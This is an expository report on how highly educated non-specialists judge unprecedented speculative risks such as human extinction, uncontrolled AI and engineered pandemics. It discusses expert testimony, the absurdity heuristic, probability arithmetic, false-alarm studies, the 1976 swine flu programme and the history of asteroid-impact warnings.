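# How highly educated non-specialists judge unprecedented and speculative risks

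## What the question is and what evidence bears on it

An unprecedented speculative risk is a possible catastrophe that has never happened, that specialists disagree about, and for which the explanation of how it would happen rests partly on theory. Examples include an engineered pathogen that causes a pandemic and kills most of humanity, an artificial intelligence (AI) that its makers can no longer control, and climate warming that feeds on itself until societies collapse. A small number of specialists warn of such events, and a much larger number of people must decide what to believe without being able to test the science themselves. They may dismiss a real danger or devote money and attention to a false alarm.

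Human extinction fits the definition, but a river that floods every decade does not, because an engineer can count the floods. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, observe that people usually judge risks using experience, emotion or imagination, which are of little help in judging extinction. Specialists do not agree on its likelihood either, though a survey of 80 of them found a median estimate of 6% for this century. Extinction has no past instance, but humanity may have come close. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, passes on a suggestion that the Toba supereruption of about 73,000 BCE nearly wiped out humanity. If it did, it happened long before writing, and nobody's sense of danger draws on it.

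A highly educated non-specialist is a person with advanced education and good general judgment but no training in the field the warning comes from. Examples are a newspaper editor with a history degree deciding where to place a story about a new virus, and a chemistry professor reading that AI may end the human race. The professor would be a specialist if the warning concerned a toxic gas. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) ranks people who testify on scientific questions in eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of the field. Scientists with a doctorate in another field are at the third-lowest level, and Anderson credits them with little expertise on highly technical subjects such as climate science.

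How highly educated non-specialists judge these risks matters because they edit newspapers, advise ministers, sit on courts and teach. In American courts, for example, the governing test for scientific testimony from 1923 to 1993 was whether the principle behind it had "gained general acceptance" in its field. A 1993 Supreme Court decision then recommended that judges combine four criteria, including peer review (Goldman 2001, *Experts*). Under either rule, a person trained in law decides which science a jury hears. Editors may have a more diffuse influence. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study in which Combs and Slovic tallied the deaths that two newspapers reported, and found that people's errors about how often various causes kill correlated with the papers' selective coverage at .85 and .89. The correlation does not show which came first, since editors also print what readers already fear. As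 for ministers, the 251 Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues rated governments most able to reduce the risk of extinction, at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.04 for typical citizens.

### What an outsider can check

Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if a novice cannot determine whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice doesn't know. Others are easy to understand but impossible for an outsider to verify, such as a claim that a certain mutation would let a virus spread through the air. General education helps a good deal with vocabulary but much less with verification, so a well-read person may follow an argument and be no better able to judge whether it is true. Goldman's novice recognizes this limit and gives his own opinion no weight, but educated people do not always show the same restraint.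 Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for cases where experts pass confident judgment on controversies outside their own field.

A statement that only experts can assess (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. A forecaster who is repeatedly right earns trust even from people who don't understand her methods, and Goldman thinks such track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. But by the time people can check a prediction of an unprecedented catastrophe this way, it is too late for the result to be useful. They can look at the forecaster's record on smaller predictions, but those may have required different skills.

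In the meantime, non-specialists can check other things. Goldman lists the arguments that rival experts offer, the agreement of further experts, credentials, and signs of interest or bias. Experts' interests are often the easiest of these to look up, and they can matter a lot. In a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman and holds that anyone with a high-school education and access to the Web can judge whether a scientist is honest and answers critics, and whether the trustworthy experts agree.

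Anderson's advice works less well for speculative risks. She recommends that laypeople suspend judgment where experts have not reached a consensus, and on these risks experts disagree by definition. An editor cannot suspend judgment for long, because they have to decide whether to run the story. Anderson also counts it against scientists if they go to the press or to politicians before making their case to their peers. That test is sensible for ordinary science, but a scientist who sincerely believes that disaster is close has an obvious reason to go public first.

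Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that outsiders can apply such criteria when they most need them. A well-prepared industry advocate may out-argue a real expert, and only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell whether its members agree for good reasons or out of conformity. In his view, people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have to new sources, which is of little help to those who already trust the wrong people. Who chooses to enter a field can also skew expert opinion. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a forum post, points out that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey, presumably because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, the people who have thought longest about whether AI will transform the world may have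 taken up the question because they were already inclined to think it would.

### Three cues

Non-specialists cannot settle the science themselves, so they mostly judge a claim by its content, its source, and how other people react to it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation, some directed at what a speaker says and some at who is speaking.

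Listeners check the content of a claim against their background beliefs. To understand a statement, a listener has to recall some related beliefs, and he then notices any conflict without further effort. Suppose a man believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. He knows that medical training takes many years, so he must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make whichever revision disturbs their other beliefs least. A warning that civilisation may end within decades conflicts with many beliefs at once, so doubting the speaker is usually the smaller revision. In the extreme case, people apply the absurdity heuristic, the rule of thumb that a claim that sounds bizarre is false.

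The important thing about a source is its reliability, the probability that what the speaker says on the matter in question is true. Reliability requires both competence and good will, and a person may have either on one topic and lack it on another. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a woman who can be trusted about Japanese prints, except when she has one to sell. Keeping track of this takes effort, so people often settle for a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy.

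Other people's reactions are in principle the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, however much they may influence people in practice. Sperber and colleagues note that wide acceptance of an idea is a good reason to believe it only if people came to it independently. Goldman specifies that a second believer adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's disciples agree with him either way, so even a thousand of them add no evidence. Likewise, if no one in an office worries about a distant epidemic because no one else there seems worried, forty calm colleagues provide little more evidence than one. Social signalling, which means voicing or withholding a belief because of what it tells others about oneself, makes visible reactions an even less reliable guide to real opinions.

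### Heuristics, probability and the two views

All three cues can serve as heuristics. Yudkowsky describes a heuristic as a method of thought that quickly gives a good approximate answer in many cases, and a bias as the systematic error it produces in others. For example, more English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people say the opposite because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

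Availability, the tendency to judge an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, could lead people to underestimate or overestimate unprecedented risks. Researchers who studied flood plains in the 1960s found that residents treated the worst flood in recent experience as the worst that could happen, and Yudkowsky plausibly infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction for the same reason. But people may also overestimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, because it can still be very easy to picture. The same literature includes findings that people greatly overestimate how often rare causes of death occur, and Yudkowsky himself complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were a historical case.

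In this report, a probability is a degree of belief. For dice or car accidents, probability can also mean a frequency, but there is no frequency to count for human extinction in the twenty-first century. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% is about as confident that it will happen as she would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. Her prior probability is the degree of belief she held before hearing new evidence or testimony.

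Sensible people can hear the same warning and reach very different conclusions because their priors differ. Suppose a scientist is 20 times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. A listener should then multiply the prior odds by 20. One who began at a probability of 1 in 10 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%. One who began at 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, which become 20 to 999, or about 2%. Both listeners have reasoned correctly and trust the scientist equally.

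One natural place to start is the base rate, or how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The outside view reasons from the base rate, while the inside view reasons from the details of the particular case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people rely too heavily on the inside view when they plan. The founder of a company, for instance, thinks about her product, staff and customers. An outsider may note that 44% of new businesses survive after four years, a figure Yudkowsky quotes. But that figure covers all new businesses, including small restaurants, and she may fairly object that hers is a software firm. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and it is often unclear which to use.

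It is very hard to choose a base rate for an unprecedented risk. The event itself has a base rate of zero, which proves little if the supposed cause is new, so people may judge the warning by how similar warnings turned out. A sceptic may compare it with prophecies that the world will end, all of which have failed so far. A believer may compare it with scientists' warnings about hazards in their own field, some of which came true. This choice of comparison can account for most of their disagreement.

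The inside view can also mislead. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. Added detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable. A scenario with seven steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 48% chance of happening in full. Yet a catastrophe that could come about in any of seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, has a 52% chance of happening, and people tend to underestimate combined probabilities of that kind. So even if one scenario for catastrophe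 is unlikely, there may be others that add to the total risk.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical theory, such as Goldman's or Levy's, can establish what a careful outsider would be entitled to conclude from each cue, but not what people actually do. Experiments are useful for studying behavior because the researcher changes one thing and watches what follows, but the materials are often unlike real warnings. In one well-known experiment, which Sperber and colleagues discuss, participants read made-up facts about Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star") and then saw a signal that marked each one true or false. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, which seemed to show that people believe first and doubt later. When other psychologists repeated the procedure in 2005 with statements that would be interesting if false, such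 as that Patrick is a good father, the effect disappeared.

Surveys bear more directly on the subject, but their weakness is in the questions they ask. Coleman and colleagues asked one American sample how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. In another of their samples, the question gave nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples, and the median among participants without special training was 12%. The samples also differed in date, so the examples may not account for the whole gap. In an earlier study by other researchers, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within a century. Many people also find probabilities hard to handle, and the percentage they state may have little to do with what they would support. Coleman and colleagues led participants to lower the probability at which extinction should become society's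 top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but the priority participants actually gave it hardly changed.

Forecasting contests deal with part of this problem, because the organisers score stated probabilities against what happens. Over many questions, they can check whether events that a person rates at 10% occur about one time in ten. But a contest can only score questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. It is debatable whether someone with a good short-term record will also judge unprecedented dangers well.

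Historical cases have real stakes and real decision-makers, but they are the easiest evidence to misread. In an experiment based on an actual lawsuit, 76% of people who had only the information available to a city before a flood thought the flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Among people who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent, and 56% did so even when explicitly told to avoid hindsight. Yudkowsky argues that to prevent the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which followed warning signs about its seals, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time. People also remember mainly the warnings that came true, and a danger that someone averted can look exactly like a false alarm. The best-documented cases also fit the definition imperfectly. COVID-19, for example, was a new disease, but there had been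 pandemics before.

The largest gap in this evidence is that few studies sample highly educated non-specialists as such. Coleman and colleagues recruited from online panels without selecting for education, and many of the classic experiments on bias used undergraduates. Much therefore has to be inferred from other groups. Students are bright but young, and have no professional reputation to protect. Academics do have one, but they are used to being the expert. Superforecasters are generalists selected for a record of accurate short-term forecasts, which makes them unusual almost by definition. Opinion polls broken down by education reach ordinary graduates in large numbers, but they group judges with recent business graduates, and they often cannot separate the effects of education from differences in who gets educated.

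## When a strange-sounding warning can be dismissed

Most claims that sound bizarre are false, so the absurdity heuristic, which is to dismiss claims that sound absurd, is usually right and takes almost no time. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) suggests that it mirrors the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. A claim sounds absurd if it resembles nothing typical. Yudkowsky's examples include an egg that unscrambles itself, water that flows upward, and machines that think.

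Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which the heuristic misleads people. First, they may go by appearances even when they know a law that settles the matter. A rising helium balloon looks absurd because most things fall when released, but anyone who can calculate how helium behaves in air should trust the calculation. Second, people may ignore abstract evidence, such as statistics, because the conclusion breaks a rule of everyday life. Yudkowsky's example is the disputed finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, which sounds absurd to anyone who knows that medicine cures. Third, people may apply the heuristic to subjects whose surface changes too fast for it to work. Yudkowsky thinks the future is one of these, because ordinary life changes so much in fifty years that an accurate description would have sounded absurd at the start. In 1913 American prosecutors accused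 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for saying that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before long.

He does not conclude that anything can happen. He writes that no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. A reader objected in the comments that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists understood it in 1850, and that later physicists kept it by counting mass as a form of energy. A physicist of 1850 who used the law to rule out an atomic bomb would have been wrong.

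### Worse than admitting ignorance?

Yudkowsky also makes the much stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, people who cried "absurd" predicted the future worse than if they had said "I don't know". One reader granted that many things that looked absurd a century ago have since happened, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had selected them because they happened and left out the absurd-looking predictions that failed.

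Suppose that "I don't know" means 50% on a yes-or-no question, and that "absurd" means 1%. One standard way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities she gave to what actually happened. A higher score is better. If she calls ten claims absurd and one of them comes true, her score is 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.009. Someone who said 50% every time would score about 0.001, and someone who said 10% every time would score about 0.039, the best of the three. Saying 50% every time scores better than saying 1% only if more than about 15% of the "absurd" claims come true. If "absurd" means one in a million, that threshold falls to about 5%.

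Yudkowsky does not count how often strange predictions came true, so he does not show which side of these thresholds history falls on. If every perpetual-motion machine and every apocalypse predicted for a specific date is included, the share is probably far below 5%. His claim is more plausible if he means only that people should not rule things out. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a score of zero, however well she did on everything else. Another reader distinguished between treating strangeness as some evidence against a claim and treating it as enough to conclude that the claim has almost no chance. The evidence supports the first use, but strangeness alone rarely justifies such confidence about the distant future.

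### When to stop looking

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, wrote about the same habit on the Practical Ethics blog after newspapers covered a new Cambridge project on existential risk with headlines about the *Terminator* and killer robots. In his broader version, which he calls the silliness heuristic, people dismiss a claim because it looks wrong, because it would make no practical difference to them, because low-status people believe it, or because it is politically unacceptable. Only the first reason has much to do with whether the claim is true. Sandberg adds that education and status do not protect people from the habit, and that important people are often more sensitive than others to looking foolish. He gives no data for this, but it is a reasonable guess, since important people have a reputation to lose.

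He explains that intuition fails outside experience because a quick judgement of plausibility compares a new claim with things the listener has met before. A new kind of catastrophe resembles none of them, whether or not the danger is real, so the comparison will always count against it. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a warning is absurd, but it is not a reason to believe the warning. Nobody has experience of demons either, and Sandberg agrees that research into the risk from summoning them would be a waste. Asteroids are different because astronomers know that they exist and that some cross the Earth's path. Sandberg suggests that how much effort people put into checking a claim should depend on how likely it seemed at first, how much it would matter, and how much later effort the check could save. A person can follow this advice and still end up unconvinced by the warning.

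In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander considered when to stop questioning assumptions. He had mocked a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader worried that he was relying on the absurdity heuristic. Alexander replied that every argument rests on a judgement of absurdity somewhere. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he checked that against the cost of other Saudi projects, he would be assuming that they have no secret construction technology. People have to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned all of them.

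Alexander admits he has only parts of a mediocre answer. People can keep a record of their predictions, and if events they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are giving up on strange ideas too early. They can also reconsider when someone they trust brings them contrary facts, and occasionally check something they feel sure of.

Non-specialists can also ask why a claim has come up at all. Nobody needs to investigate whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because there is no reason to think it will. But when the Saudi government proposes to spend $500 billion on a building, a sceptic has to explain why it would waste the money. Alexander's explanation is partly that people in Saudi Arabia are afraid to voice dissent. Someone who dismisses a warning from many specialists likewise needs to explain why they would give it if it were false. Such explanations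 are very easy to invent, though, and Alexander says he hates arguments of this kind.

### Why refusing a good argument can be sensible

Alexander has also made a well-known case for not listening, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it so convincing that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which were just as convincing, and then the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who each seemed to have proved their case even though their theories were incompatible. One traced Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and he now believes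 the professors.

This is correct as a matter of probability. If false arguments in some field convince a reader as often as true ones do, then finding an argument convincing should leave her prior odds unchanged. If true arguments instead convince her 90% of the time and false ones 60%, being convinced multiplies her odds by 1.5, which raises a probability of 1% to only about 1.5%.

Highly educated people need this defence too. A law student who commented on the essay had studied compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law by eight votes to one. The dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. As the student says, he may just have been lucky, but a judge who distrusted clever arguments about heredity would also have voted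 against the law.

Alexander could defer to archaeologists, who agree that Velikovsky was wrong. But specialists disagree about unprecedented speculative risks, so a person who refuses to weigh arguments about them is left with whatever she already believed. Alexander also concedes that only people who are willing to weigh arguments, at least in some areas, can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider the possibility.

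In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends falling back on what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. As a rough guide to who counts, he suggests the top 10% of people with an education equivalent to the Ivy League's. He calls their shared standards of reasoning "elite common sense". He imagines the world's cleverest creationist debating an ordinary high-school student who believes in evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change his mind, because he knows that some people could beat him whichever side he argued.

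Beckstead also advises paying more attention to what sensible people conclude than to the reasons they give. Villagers in Java treated night blindness in children by dripping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Researchers could not see how this would help until they noticed that the villagers then fed the child the rest of the liver, which is rich in vitamin A. Similarly, a person may dismiss a warning for a poor reason and still be right.

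Beckstead accepts that elite common sense is often wrong, but says the question is whether it is wrong more often than you are. A more serious problem is that his trustworthy coalition consists largely of highly educated non-specialists. If each of them believes what the others seem to believe, their agreement is little better evidence than agreement among a guru's disciples. Beckstead himself thinks his approach is less helpful where people are unwilling to consider arguments carefully, and he expects people to try less hard to be accurate when the consequences are far off. Many people show the same unwillingness and lack of effort when they hear warnings about the end of civilisation.

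Beckstead's approach can also count against the sceptic. Some people say they suspend judgement about whether anyone can improve the very long-term future. But he points out that they usually act as if the expected effect of trying were very close to zero, which is itself a strong and precise claim.

### From "possible" to "likely enough to matter"

Some people grant that a warning is probably wrong but argue that it deserves attention anyway. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell writes that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, meaning when each outcome is multiplied by its probability. David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to how people use this reasoning. He says that when critics call a claim implausible and say it lacks evidence, its defenders often offer no more evidence.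 Instead, they say the claim surely has some nontrivial probability, such as 1%, and rely on the size of the stakes to make their case.

Thorstad replies that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities without limit. His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, in which someone ties up every future human and plays them Christmas carols forever. Nobody can strictly rule this out, but Thorstad would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Rival stories about the future cannot all be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, and most of them must be tiny. A strong, detailed claim about the future should therefore get a trivial probability by default, and anyone who wants a higher one has to argue for it.

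Thorstad's main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis. In its strong versions, the risk of an existential catastrophe is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century, but within a few centuries it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more and stay low for perhaps a million years. The argument that preventing extinction now would secure a vast future depends on something like this, because if the risk stayed high, humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Thorstad does not think it obvious that all these claims together deserve a probability of 1%, or even of one in 100,000. He adds that if an argument needs three independent claims, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

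Chappell answered in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, using illustrative numbers. He complained that Thorstad, in earlier work, had called the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive as if that were enough to set it aside. He also thinks the carols are far less credible than the time of perils.

Chappell is right that a warning can't be dismissed just because it is probably false. But Thorstad is right that someone has to justify the 1%, and Chappell concedes that his own figures will persuade only people whose priors are close to his. Their dispute is about the value of enormous future populations, which many listeners can leave out. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A listener who counts only those deaths doesn't need the time of perils hypothesis, but she still needs a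 reason to think that 1% is about right.

Extreme confidence that nothing will happen also needs support. A comment under Sandberg's post gives the example of a risk of one in seven billion. Someone who is 99.9% certain of an argument cannot establish a figure that low with it alone, because there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is wrong. They would need three or four independent arguments of that quality. Thorstad's low default can support such confidence about an arbitrary story such as the carols, but it gives much less support when a danger has a known mechanism.

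### The arithmetic of long arguments

Many warnings depend on a series of steps, and experienced forecasters tend to distrust them for that reason. The chances multiply, so ten steps at 90% each leave an overall chance of only about 35%. Small disagreements about each step can make a large difference to the overall chance. It is about 90% if each step is 99% likely, and about 3% if each is 70% likely.

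Separate routes to the same disaster make it more likely. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, because the chance of escaping all ten is about 60%.

How to combine the probabilities in a warning depends on what would prevent the disaster. If breaking any one link is enough, the probabilities multiply and the risk shrinks, but if people have to block every route, the risks accumulate. Yudkowsky argues that the risk of extinction in the next century accumulates, because extinction could result from any of several dangers or from one that nobody has foreseen. Many real warnings combine both structures. A sceptic may be right that a particular pandemic scenario needs ten steps, each with a 74% chance, and so has only a 5% chance overall. But if there are ten independent scenarios like it, the chance that at least one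 happens is about 40%.

The combined chance of the ten routes depends on whether they are independent. If all ten require one condition, such as cheap equipment for making viruses, and that condition has a 30% chance of arising, each route can still have a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 40% to about 25%. No number of further routes could raise it above 30%. Dependence between the steps within a route, however, usually makes that route more likely. In a world where someone has already designed and made a lethal virus, its release is more likely than it seems today, so people who estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened will often underestimate the chance of the whole chain.

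A chain of reasoning also differs from a chain of events. If an argument has a 35% chance of being sound, its conclusion has at least a 35% chance of being true, because it may be true for some other reason. If the conclusion has a 5% chance of being true when the argument is unsound, its total chance is about 38%. Refuting an argument for a danger therefore returns the listener to the probability she gave the danger before hearing the argument, which need not be zero.

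A reassurance can also depend on several claims all being true. Yudkowsky imagines someone who says a technology is safe because of five separate claims, any one of which could mean extinction if it were false. If each claim is 90% certain and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. But if there are five independent safeguards, each 90% likely to work and able to stop the disaster alone, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000.

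Well-educated people can misjudge how much concern a danger deserves. Yudkowsky reports an experiment with Wharton business students who were about to fly to Bangkok. Students offered an average of $17.19 for insurance against terrorism on the flight home from Thailand. Others offered an average of $7.44 to insure the entire trip, although that policy covered everything in the narrower one. People may well worry too much about a specific danger and too little about a general one.

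### Do predictions of doom always fail?

Sceptics sometimes dismiss a warning without examining its details, on the grounds that predictions of doom always fail. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested a version of this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. The report's first volume, published in 2001, covered only real dangers on which governments had failed to act. Its editors had asked industry representatives for cases where governments had acted on false alarms, but received no suitable examples, so Hansen and Tickner searched for some themselves.

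They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, mostly in a handful of works. They accepted a case as a false positive only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real. Only four cases qualified. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, which harmed high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was unsettled. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on and cases where critics had considered only part of the risk.

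These results count against the claim that warnings always fail. Even on lists that critics had drawn up to show overreaction, about a third of the dangers were real. But four in 88 is not the rate of false alarms among all warnings, because the sample came from accusations of overreaction and nobody knows how many warnings there were in total. The study's strict definition also excludes many things most people would call false alarms. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong, and it led British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, but a sample of this kind cannot show that.

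They also searched only for environmental and health cases. In those fields, researchers can often test a warning by giving a substance to rats and counting tumours, or by comparing exposed people with unexposed people. These cases are weak evidence about warnings for which no such test exists.

Arguments from history have the same sampling problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Ten vindicated warnings described in a book could have come from a total of twenty warnings or ten thousand. To find out, someone would have to list all the warnings made in a given period, regardless of how they turned out, and then follow each one up.

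One of the four accepted false positives shows how reasonable a false alarm can look. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics also suggested it would return. President Gerald Ford, a lawyer by training, met the country's leading influenza experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. He then asked Congress for $135 million.

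The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when health officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what people knew at the time. That seems fair as a judgment of the danger, but Ford's advisers had less drastic options. One member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the minutes show that the committee never really discussed the idea. In Britain, researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms.

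This warning did not sound absurd, and its resemblance to the epidemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 made it persuasive. Another failed forecast also described a familiar kind of disaster. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine was an old and familiar disaster, and Ehrlich was a professor at Stanford, although his research was on butterflies. There were famines in that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, and new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. Even if people averted the disaster, the forecast was wrong, because Ehrlich had written that the deaths would come in spite of any emergency programmes. The underlying worry may still have been reasonable.

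### The asteroid that stopped being funny

Warnings about asteroid impacts sounded ridiculous but turned out to be well founded. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part in the events, recounts them in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). A Harvard astronomer wrote about the danger in 1941. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs, and the next year a NASA workshop estimated the risk to civilisation. According to Chapman, an object more than a kilometre wide strikes about once in 100,000 years, or a chance of about one in a thousand per century.

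The workshop's report never appeared, mainly because its chairman was too busy to finish it. When Chapman and a colleague proposed a talk on the modern hazard for a scientific conference in 1988, the organisers rejected it, then allowed them a poster. Columnists and humorists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle after he expressed concern about asteroids in a speech. Astronomers called this kind of reaction the "giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who later ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, remembered in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that people would laugh and ask when an impact had last happened.

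The asteroid search faced obstacles besides laughter. At the request of Congress, NASA set up a committee, which proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. Chapman says that the NASA official in charge saw the subject as competing with the basic research he preferred, and by 1993 less than $500,000 was available to improve the search. Some supporters also hurt the cause. Edward Teller, a champion of the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, wanted to practise by deflecting an asteroid with a bomb. Journalists reasonably suspected that weapons scientists were looking for new work after the Cold War, but the scientists' motives had no bearing on how often asteroids hit the Earth.

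In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, and one of them produced a fireball five miles wide. Newsweek (2014) credits the impacts with alarming Congress into funding a search for dangerous objects. Legislators had finally seen an example, but astronomers learned little that was new about the risk to the Earth. Chapman says that their estimates were already robust by 1990 and not very different from those of decades before. Attitudes also changed slowly. Chapman still called the funding minimal in 1998, and he thought that two Hollywood films of that summer were starting to make people take the subject seriously. In 2003 an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development told Lyman, in *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, that the giggle factor was still the biggest barrier.

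In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, to change its path. A European probe, Hera, has now reached the asteroid, and *First close-up look at asteroid NASA knocked off course* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the probe's measurements should help turn the experiment into a repeatable method of defence. The first close images show a crater the size of a sports stadium, according to *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid* (Lea, 25 November 2026).

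Other ridiculed warnings may not hold up as well as the one about asteroids. Astronomers could count craters on the Moon and calculate how often impacts occur, so the probability did not depend on anyone's intuition. They can also find a particular asteroid and work out whether it will hit. When astronomers announced in March 1998 that a mile-wide object had a small chance of striking Earth in 2028, others corrected the error within a day. There is no comparable record from which to calculate the risk of engineered pathogens or runaway technologies. The asteroid case shows that ridicule is a poor test of a warning when good evidence exists, but it does not show how to judge a warning when such evidence is missing.

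### Why no record contains a fulfilled warning of extinction

People now accept the asteroid warning, although nobody has seen an impact on the scale that worried Chapman. Nobody could ever see a warning of human extinction fulfilled. Anyone who reviews past forecasts of extinction must be alive to do it, so they will find that every forecast whose date has passed was wrong.

Suppose that on a thousand planets each generation of specialists warns of extinction, and each warning has a 20% chance of being right. After ten warnings, about 107 planets will still have inhabitants. On another thousand planets, where each warning has only a 0.1% chance of being right, about 990 will. Historians on every surviving planet will report that all ten warnings were false, so their records will look the same whether the danger was large or negligible. A sceptic may answer that a survivor is more likely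 to live on one of the safer planets, because more of those planets survive. Philosophers disagree about whether and how far survival counts as evidence in this way.

Failed predictions can still discredit particular forecasters and methods. A preacher who has wrongly predicted the end of the world four times has shown that his method does not work. Catastrophes that kill a tenth or a third of a population leave survivors who can record them, so people can learn something from their frequency about the larger disasters that similar causes might produce, but much less about disasters from new causes.

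## How much an expert's word should count

When a specialist gives a warning that sounds absurd, a careful listener takes the danger somewhat more seriously and trusts the specialist somewhat less. With a few assumptions, the listener can calculate how much to change each judgment. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe two models for this calculation in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*.

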